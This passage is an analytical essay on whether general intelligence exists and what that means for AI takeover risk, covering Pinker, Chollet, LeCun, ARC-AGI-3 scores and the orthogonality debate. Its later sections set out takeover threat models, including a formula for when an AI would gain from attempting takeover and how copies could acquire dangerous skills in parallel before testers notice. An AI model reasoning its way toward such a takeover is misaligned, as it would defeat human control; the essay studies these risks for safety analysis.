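The two continued their debate in July 2022 in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker now said that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they met it, but that the same is true of Superman. Being able to imagine flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength in one body does not mean that any physiology could produce them all. Machines do fly and see X-rays, but each ability relies on its own technology. He also thought IQ was no help, because it measures differences among people and has no bearing on AI.

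Aaronson took this as a change of position. Pinker now seemed to think superintelligence was coherent but impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, rather than incoherent, like a square circle. In that case, Aaronson argued, Pinker needed a reason to think the human brain was close to the physical limit. Aaronson doubted that it was, for some of the same biological reasons as Kaura, and because the brain did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. He wrote that people can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools because there is still so much that people do better. He asked Pinker whether machines that did everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or whether Pinker would still call them just tools.

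The Superman comparison also leaves out what machines can do together. An air force is dangerous even though its flight, radar and missiles are in different machines. Aaronson had made a similar point about AI in June. If every system had a narrow goal, such as proving one theorem or making one film, but outperformed the best humans at it, people would still hand over one task after another until they had very little left to do. He thought that was reason enough to work on keeping AI systems within human rules.

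### The forecasts against AI in 2026

Pinker has not changed his mind. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate, he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In November he published an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens by mocking a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence.

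In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will surpass people. Comparing the models doesn't require any mysterious quantity. If GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at practically every task, it outranks GPT-3 as a professional center fielder outranks Felten. The claim that models will surpass people is less secure, because each model could beat the one before it at everything and the series could still level off below people at some tasks. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level.

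Pinker's more specific expectations have held up poorly. In 2022 he doubted that each larger GPT model would avoid the blunders of the last. One of these blunders was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more, a question GPT-4 could answer. In September 2026, Mukunda (2026) wrote in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, three years after the company said its models were good at grade-school maths.

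Pinker had written that even if larger GPT models avoided the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is", so the failure of his forecast does not refute his definition. The evidence against his picture of separate gadgets is stronger. His earlier essay described AI systems as idiot savants that could do only tasks without stepwise or abstract reasoning, and that could hardly cope with problems they were not set up to solve. That was a fair description of many systems at the time, but the models of 2026 write proofs, which consist of abstract reasoning in steps. They also translate, write poems and forecast political events, often without training aimed at those skills, as Alexander notes. Pinker expected people to build a translator as a separate gadget, but translation is now one of the uses of a general model.

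Kelly's Swiss army knife analogy has also held up poorly, since general models now do many jobs very well. He was more accurate about the effort progress requires. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it advances level by level, and that each level takes exponentially more computation. In a comment on the 2022 debate, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly wrote that a model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, not ten times better, and that one 100 times larger costs about 10,000 times as much to train. Since then, companies have paid for the computation to reach several more levels, and the models have progressed from sums to problems involving the Navier-Stokes equations.

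Kelly wrote that no single system would do everything better than people, and Pinker said in a 2023 interview that there would probably always be some challenges at which humans win. That forecast still stands, since the leading systems that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 had trouble counting the objects in an image. But it would hold even if counting were the only task at which people did better, so it gives little reassurance about hacking or weapons design.

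### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale but draw a less comforting conclusion. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "savant systems", which are broader than a chess program but have uneven abilities. A savant system need never pass through the human-level stage that many writers expect between narrow AI and superintelligence. Its developers would have to make it worse at some tasks to match an ordinary adult. Schneider warns that people who wait for an AI to behave just like a person before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

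Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar" kind that thinks like us. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI systems do neither, so people may easily misjudge what they can do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly then gets it badly wrong. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that humans lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single absurd mistake shows only that a system has a blind spot, not that it understands nothing, as some critics claim. They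 add that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

This is good advice for judging the imagined specialist, because a company that watched it mismanage a small budget might decide it was harmless and never test its hacking. Their case against any overall score is less certain, because it depends partly on abilities being only weakly correlated. If the correlations in AI systems were strong, a single score would lose much less information, although a system could still have a dangerous ability that didn't fit the pattern.

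### Dangerous profiles without a scale

Kelly and Pinker have a good case against treating "superintelligence" as a single quantity. But the argument that a few superhuman abilities could be enough for catastrophe doesn't depend on such a quantity, since neither Bostrom's superpowers nor a minimal set of abilities requires an overall intelligence score. Kaura argues that the list of problems that are trivial for an AI and insurmountable for people does not have to be very long before it becomes worrying.

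Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can make many exact copies of itself, and one that can create a greater mind, which then creates a greater one still. The second could start an intelligence explosion, which he otherwise considers very unlikely. He does not rule out a superhuman AI that threatens human existence. He compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some preparation but should not determine all other plans. He also supports work on making AI friendly.

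Pinker thinks that viewing AI systems as gadgets makes the real dangers easier to see. A system built to replace workers may cause unemployment, and people may misuse one built to deceive. He expects as many hazards as there are AI systems, each with its own remedy, just as societies deal separately with falls, fires and drownings. By this reasoning, a gadget that can break into any bank is a hazard even if it can do nothing else. His approach works less well for a single model that can hack, persuade and write software for anyone who asks, because separate remedies, like separate tripwires, may miss a dangerous combination of abilities. His other main argument, that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, is about the goals of AI systems and does not address the danger from people who use them to seek power.

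The many-abilities view does more to change expectations about how quickly AI will advance. A commenter on Kaura's essay argued that if minds consist of many specialised parts, developers will improve them part by part, and a weak part will hold back the rest. This would make it harder for a single AI to redesign itself alone and race ahead of everyone, and more likely that the world would contain billions of different AIs. The commenter accepted that these AIs would eventually overtake people, but thought this no worse than a new generation taking over from its parents, since minds that complex would probably matter morally too. It would still be a takeover if the AIs kept control despite people's objections.

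## Chollet and LeCun: every mind is specialised

Kelly argued from the trade-offs that engineers face. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network software, added an argument from a mathematical theorem. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* denied that general intelligence exists and said that every mind is specialised for a particular set of problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet has since proposed a way to measure general intelligence and helps run the best-known tests of it.

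### A brain and its surroundings

Chollet wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in "the problem of being human". He imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus's body. It might never learn to use eight arms, because it is built to work with grasping hands and with eyes in a moving head. He thought culture mattered as much as the body. He said that feral children, who grow up without human company, cannot acquire language when they return to society, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago never learned to read.

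Chollet therefore argued that improving only the brain would achieve little, like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. If a better brain were enough, he said, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. He thought hard problems were solved by civilisation, with its books, tools and billions of brains, and he expected bottlenecks to slow any AI that tried to improve itself.

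Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply, agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but sees no reason it must need much. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. People could probably learn to steer a robotic octopus from a console, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He also thinks that very clever people are poor evidence about AI, because all human brains have much the same size, speed and design. No human could have worked out Go alone and then beaten the world's masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself.

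Go is unusually convenient for a program to learn, though, because it can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Chollet's argument is stronger for skills that take practice on real people or institutions, such as running a political campaign, than for hacking, which a program can practise on copies of real software. Training data also gives AI models much of the culture that Chollet thought a mind needs.

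### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet took the theorem to prove that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 as a result about searching for good solutions. Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search method tries *m* different candidates in turn, choosing each one in the light of the scores so far, and ends up with a sequence of scores *d*. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any sequence *d*,

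Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f* from X to Y. If all these problems are equally likely, every method has the same chance of getting any given sequence of scores, and so the same average performance as picking candidates at random.

The same thing happens with predictions. Suppose the task is to predict the last bit of a three-bit string from the first two, and all eight strings from 000 to 111 are equally likely. The rule "repeat the second bit" is right for four strings, 000, 011, 100 and 111. The rules "always say 0" and "say the opposite of the second bit" are also right for four strings each. No rule can do better, because each opening pair, such as 01, begins one string that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1, and any rule gets exactly one of them right.

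The result depends on the strings being equally likely. Suppose that 000 and 111 each come up 40 per cent of the time and the other six share the remaining 20 per cent equally. "Repeat the second bit" is then right about 87 per cent of the time, "always say 0" is right half the time, and "say the opposite" is right about 13 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the real world is like this second case, because it is not a random draw from all possible worlds. He illustrates this with predictions about a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips, giving heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, or about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon does well with a coin of any bias, and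 if the coin is fair, it does little worse than always giving heads a 50 per cent chance. A person, unlike Laplace's rule, can notice that the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer could carry out in full, would learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

Each of these methods handles more of the world's patterns than the one before, which Yudkowsky calls being more general. People can walk on the Moon because physics works there as it does on Earth. They would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but nobody needs to know how AI would perform there. Aaronson called Chollet's use of the theorem "not a promising sign".

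Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. People are no better than chimpanzees when performance is averaged over all possible problems, but that does not protect chimpanzees from people. His reply still leaves open how much real tasks have in common, which only evidence about actual systems can settle. The world could be orderly enough for one learner to beat guesswork at everything, and still varied enough that skill at designing molecules is little help in politics.

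Boaz Barak takes a position between the two on his blog, Windows on Theory. He agrees with Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. But he rejects the title of Chollet's essay and its claim that science advances at a steady pace, because scientists keep using their discoveries to build better research tools. He thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough, which is close to Karnofsky's argument from numbers. He finds treating algorithms as a new species no more useful than explaining the weather by gods. Despite his doubts about "intelligence", he thinks there is a real chance that people will create a technology that destroys them.

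### Intelligence as efficient learning

Two years later Chollet gave a definition of his own. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated scope of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's priors, meaning what it knew before it started, and of its experience, meaning the practice it has had. It also allows for generalisation difficulty, which is how far the tasks differ from anything the system has practised. In outline, a system earns credit on each task for the skill it reaches, multiplied by

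generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, but one needs ten hands and the other ten thousand. The first is much more intelligent at games of this kind. Chollet separates skill from intelligence because a developer can give a system skill through enough data or built-in knowledge without making it able to handle anything new.

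The definition also avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it averages over a chosen scope of problems, not every possible problem. For general AI, Chollet recommends a human scope, with starting knowledge similar to people's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

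Chollet's measure scores how efficiently a system learns, not how dangerous it is. A system that had practised on every known security flaw might hack extremely well and still score badly, because it had needed so much practice. The imagined specialist could be like this. A defender should worry about what such a system can do, however inefficiently it learned.

Chollet still holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that high skill doesn't prove high intelligence. He has also said that making models bigger would not be enough. His main evidence, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, was that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 per cent on his first test, where people scored above 95. Scores rose sharply only with systems that adapt while working on a problem, for example by reasoning step by step.

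But he does not deny that AI could become as general as people. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build a system that writes a new program for each unfamiliar problem and keeps the useful parts for later. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, discusses what it would take to reach "human-level general intelligence". His later work gives little support to people who cite his 2017 essay as proof that AGI is impossible.

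### Games without instructions

The foundation's tests are named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

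Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for very fast solutions. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

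A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that shows it the game and stores what it has done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows long. Faisal (2026) gives the later scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

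| Date in 2026 | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | Short prompt, no harness or tools | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard harness | 49.8% |
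| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider adapter | 97.5% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |

The March setup may have differed from the standard harness, so the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is only a rough measure of how much the models improved. Memory explains much of the rest of the rise. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described GPT-5.6's results when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

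Constantin (2026) argues that Astra's 99.9 per cent came from the harness, not the model. This would be a serious objection if the harness contained hints about the games. The foundation had seen that happen with a harness that Duke University researchers built around a few public games, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one version of a game but left it at 0 on another game. According to ARC Prize, the provider adapter contains no strategies and only stops the model from losing its train of thought. A person who forgot the reasoning behind every move would play badly too. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do when it is set up well.

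By the foundation's criterion, AI has now learned these games about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It did this partly by writing down each game's rules in a compact notation it had devised, which is very different from recalling a memorised answer. In March the foundation called the test the only unsaturated one of its kind, but six months later the gap it measured had almost closed.

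However, the score covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts moves in the game but not thinking, cost or training. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $20 for each game they completed. The score also isn't adjusted for what a model practised before the test, although Chollet's definition requires this. The foundation believes that leading models had already absorbed the style of its first two tests, by accident or design. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being told it.

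Small specialised systems also do surprisingly well. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the second test. The winning score in the previous year's competition was 24.03 per cent. Solving these puzzles is therefore partly a separate competency, and a high score does not prove that a system learns everything else equally fast.

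The third test is still more informative about the risk of takeover than a quiz is, because it requires a system to explore, work out how something behaves, choose a goal and change its plan after a surprise. Soares says an AI would have to do much the same when people put obstacles in its way. But the games pause until the player moves, and they contain no opponent looking for the player's weaknesses. A score of 100 per cent therefore shows that a model can learn a new situation quickly, but not whether it could do so while opponents were learning about it.

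The foundation calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and changes its tests as the gap changes. In the spring it considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach. By December the organisers were citing AI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They plan a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

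### LeCun, Hassabis and "universal" intelligence

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further than Chollet does now. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. For example, he said people play chess terribly because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

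Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models approximate versions of the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

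Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had given "universal intelligence" a precise meaning in 2007. They defined it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), with the sum over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, such as a person or a program, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, each of which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards that add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

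The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because simple environments count for more, so one agent can score higher than another. The weights have the same effect as the 40 per cent chances for 000 and 111. But nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment.

LeCun is right that people are nowhere near the top of this scale, because countless computable environments would baffle them, but Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean reaching the top. However, his definition is too weak to be very useful, because it sets no limit on time or memory. An old laptop with endless storage could also learn anything computable if it had billions of years. In a conflict, the important measure is how many of the tasks that come up in this world a system can handle in time. A system could be dangerously general by this measure and still be specialised by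 LeCun's standard.

LeCun adds, much as Pinker does, that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. But this distinction doesn't protect against people who want to dominate and have AI to help them.

### Would an adaptable specialist be safer?

LeCun and three colleagues have since proposed that AI research aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). An SAI system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. SAI is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills. LeCun and his colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no need to compare it with people.

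Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have limited memory, time and attention, so even if their brains were Turing machines they could handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They add that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same parts of the network. They therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at either task.

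Like Kelly's rule about trade-offs, this holds only between designs with equal resources. The argument about infinitely many tasks is also weak when applied to a list of six superpowers or nine dangerous capabilities. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some successful models send each input to a specialised part of the network. That internal specialisation would make no difference to the victim of an attack by such a model.

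They are sceptical of current language models because errors build up over many steps, just as the risk of failure grows with each obstacle in a plan. A model that made a mistake at one step in a thousand would complete 10,000 steps correctly less than once in 20,000 attempts, if mistakes were independent and never corrected. Models that check their work can do much better, as the long proofs of 2026 show.

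An SAI system would have general capability in the sense that matters for catastrophe, whatever its designers called it. People can hack, persuade, design weapons and plan coups, so by definition the system could learn to do all of these better than they can. The restriction to useful tasks doesn't exclude any of them, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, and a harmful task can be useful to the person who wants it done.

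One difference is that the system might not have the dangerous skills yet. Suppose it starts at 5 in everything, and a catastrophe requires 9 in hacking, 9 in persuasion and 5 in planning. Learning the skills one after another takes the sum of the learning times, but separate copies that each learn one skill need only the longest of them. If hacking and persuasion each take a week to learn, a single copy is ready in two weeks and a pair of copies in one. The pair would also avoid one skill interfering with the other. A tester on the first day would see an unremarkable generalist, so safety tests would have to measure how fast the system learns as well as what it can already do.

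A system would learn some skills more slowly than others. It can attack practice networks thousands of times a day, but it cannot rehearse a coup in a real country and start again when it fails. People might also notice its attempts or refuse to supply the data it needs.

The safety of SAI therefore depends largely on who decides what it learns. If engineers have to collect data and retrain the system for each new skill, they can choose not to teach it hacking, and they know roughly which specialists exist. Goldfeder and colleagues favour combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how they coordinate, which would give people another place to intervene. But a system that learns during use, as the players of ARC-AGI-3 must, could pick up a skill that nobody had approved. Faster adaptation would bring the system closer to their definition of SAI, but would also leave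 people less time to notice the new skill.

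## Where the risk argument relies on competencies coming together

Doubts about general intelligence weaken the case for AI takeover risk only if a takeover requires many competencies at once. Readers can easily miss this requirement in a story about superintelligence, because the system has every competency from the start. Listing the argument's premises makes the requirement clearer.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the usual case in three parts. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use only two premises, one about superintelligence escaping human control and one about its goals. Neither version has a premise about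 warnings, but a takeover that catches people unprepared needs one. With that step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems with roughly human ability across the board.
2. Those systems will help to build better ones, and before long some system will be a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.
3. The superintelligence will pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and its intelligence will not lead it to give them up.
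4. It will be able to take lasting control of human affairs, even if people resist.
5. No smaller disaster will happen first and lead people to prevent the takeover.
6. Therefore, AI will probably take over unless developers learn to give such systems safe goals in time.

### Superintelligence by definition

The first two premises assume, through their definitions of superintelligence, that the competencies arrive together. Bostrom's definition requires breadth, and the one in *The Problem*, an online essay, covers "all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. It is therefore easy to show that a superintelligent system could hack, persuade and design weapons, since a system that couldn't would not count as superintelligent. It is much harder to show that such a system will exist, and when.

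Suppose *Tᵢ* is the year in which AI first reaches the required level in competency *i*. Superintelligence arrives with the last competency, in the year max *Tᵢ*. A takeover becomes possible once AI has all the competencies in any one minimal set *S*, provided that a single system or a cooperating group can combine them. That happens in the year

min over all sets *S* of (max *Tᵢ* for *i* in *S*).

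If AI becomes superhuman at hacking in two years, at persuasion in five and at robotics in fifteen, and hacking and persuasion are enough for a takeover, the danger begins ten years before superintelligence. If a takeover needs all three, the danger and superintelligence begin together, and superhuman hacking after two years does not mean the danger has begun. The definition of superintelligence still applies if competencies arrive separately, but people can then infer little from the date of superintelligence about when the danger begins.

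*The Problem* predicts that superintelligence will quickly follow "human-level generality", and cites Go as part of its evidence. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that AI can pass through the human range quickly at a single task, but not that it will do so at different tasks at the same time. AI could spend only a year at human level in each competency, yet reach that level in some competencies decades after others.

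### An explosion of one ability

An intelligence explosion could begin with a system that is good at only some things. Philosophers who defend the idea have restated it without using the word "intelligence". Their version requires an ability, such as programming, that lets a system build a successor with even more of the same ability. It also requires that this ability lead to others, such as skill at science or war. The first system need not have these other skills itself, since an AI programmer that cannot persuade anybody might still build a system that can.

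If skill at AI research did not bring other competencies with it, the intelligence explosion would produce programs that were extraordinarily good at writing programs but no better at anything else. The second premise therefore holds even when competencies arrive separately, provided that this skill leads to the others. Otherwise, the premise amounts only to a prediction that AI research will speed up.

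The premise also requires the process to be fast. Grace points out that feedback loops run at very different speeds. For example, technology already helps people improve technology without a sudden explosion. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the expected explosion depends on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that Bostrom's defense of it fails. This objection applies whether competencies arrive together or separately, but it is stronger if they arrive separately, because the steps that AI still does badly would limit the speed of research.

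### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the risk argument are true but argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between them. One premise, that superintelligence would escape control, is about general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but goes further. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They take this thesis to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

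They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A mind that greatly exceeds people in all domains should be able to do the same. Even a person brought up to care only about making paperclips could reconsider that goal.

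If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a loss of control. AlphaGo is already superhuman at reaching its goal, but to threaten anyone it would have to step outside the "frame" of the board and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They argue that a system able to realise this should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they call it arbitrary to assume otherwise.

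The mathematician Häggström (2021) gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider the statement that killing all humans is bad. Whether it would agree depends on what "bad" means. If it means winning fewer games, the statement may be false, and intelligence helps a system reject false statements. If it means causing suffering, the system could agree and still not care.

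Häggström also doubts that reflection would change the system's goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them. He allows for unusual cases, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal, and promises to preserve 10¹⁷ of them if it does.

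Häggström's reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and feel compelled to obey. Philosophers disagree about each of these conditions. Häggström doubts that all three hold but gives the possibility some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

Häggström makes the stronger argument here, because "general" can mean either breadth, the ability to do well at many tasks, or a readiness to question one's own final goals. Taking control of the world requires breadth, but a system could have that breadth and never question its goals. Müller and Cannon's example of an instrumental definition, from Legg and Hutter, includes breadth, since it refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". Häggström's reply also doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, since he treats intelligence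 as having many dimensions.

The third premise is easier to defend if competencies arrive separately. If moral reasoning is one competency among many, a system could have very little of it while being superb at hacking and planning. Such a system would be even less likely to reconsider its goals. But Müller and Cannon are right that a system has to understand much more than a Go board before it can threaten people, and this counts against a takeover by a very narrow system. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

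### How easy would a takeover be?

Carlsmith notes that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. The fourth premise needs some version of this assumption, and so does the third, because the ease of a takeover affects whether an AI would want to attempt one. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over involves almost no risk or effort. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, leaving the world alone might be the better plan.

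Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *s*, a failed one at *f*, and its best peaceful alternative at *b*. It expects to gain from an attempt only if its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* > (*b* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 80, it gains from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. A system with all six of Bostrom's superpowers might have that chance, but a specialist with only one or two probably would not. The calculation assumes that the system judges its own chances well. A specialist that is bad at planning might attempt a takeover that a better planner would reject.

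An AI with few ways to win is also easier to restrain. Training it not to lie or hack may be enough if those are its only two ways to win, but is of little use if it has many others. The third and fourth premises are therefore both weaker if competencies arrive separately, as long as most ways to win require competencies the AI still lacks.

Grace gives further reasons to think a takeover would be hard. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. So Grace would not expect a single system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo the whole project. A very large number of copies might, as in Karnofsky's argument from numbers, but Grace replies that anyone making that argument then has to show how much thinking AI systems will do in total and how much of it they will devote to seizing power.

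She also notes that tasks differ in headroom, the room for improvement above human level. No machine can do better at noughts and crosses than a careful person, and the weather may be too chaotic for AI to forecast much further ahead than people can. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, but she regards the amount as an open question. Persuasion may have less than hacking if people soon learn to resist better advertisements. If a takeover needs every competency on a list, the one with the least headroom limits the whole plan, but if there are several routes, a system can choose one that does not need that competency.

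Grace observes that much of the standard argument applies to large companies, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things far beyond any individual. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end human control of the world. Being better than any one person at a wide range of tasks is evidently not enough for a takeover. The comparison is imperfect because companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime, and a company made up of AI systems might have nobody who would.

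### Must a conqueror be near the best at everything?

Some sceptics expect developers to build AI that does not want to kill or enslave everyone well before they build AI that is capable of conquering the planet, partly because conquest requires so many skills at once. They argue that a conqueror would have to be close to the best in the world at strategy, cybersecurity, engineering, weapons research and managing people, all at the same time. It would also face opponents who specialise in each, so even the best all-rounder could lose to a team of specialists.

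No human comes close to this standard. If six abilities were unrelated, only one person in 10¹⁸ would be in the top thousandth for all six, and far fewer than 10¹⁸ people have ever lived. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one person in a thousand would be. The strength of the sceptics' argument therefore depends on how strongly AI competencies are correlated.

Defenders of the risk argument reply that general-purpose models improve at many skills at once. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, apart from tasks that GPT-3 had already mastered and tasks that neither could do. A person usually improves in only a few fields in a year. Companies also have reasons to train AI in most of the areas on the sceptics' list, because running a multinational business takes many of the same abilities as taking control of people.

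The sceptics answer that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is like a child growing from 10 to 20. Almost every ability improves during those years, but the best adults in each field are still specialists. The sceptics expect the best AI system for each task to be specialised too.

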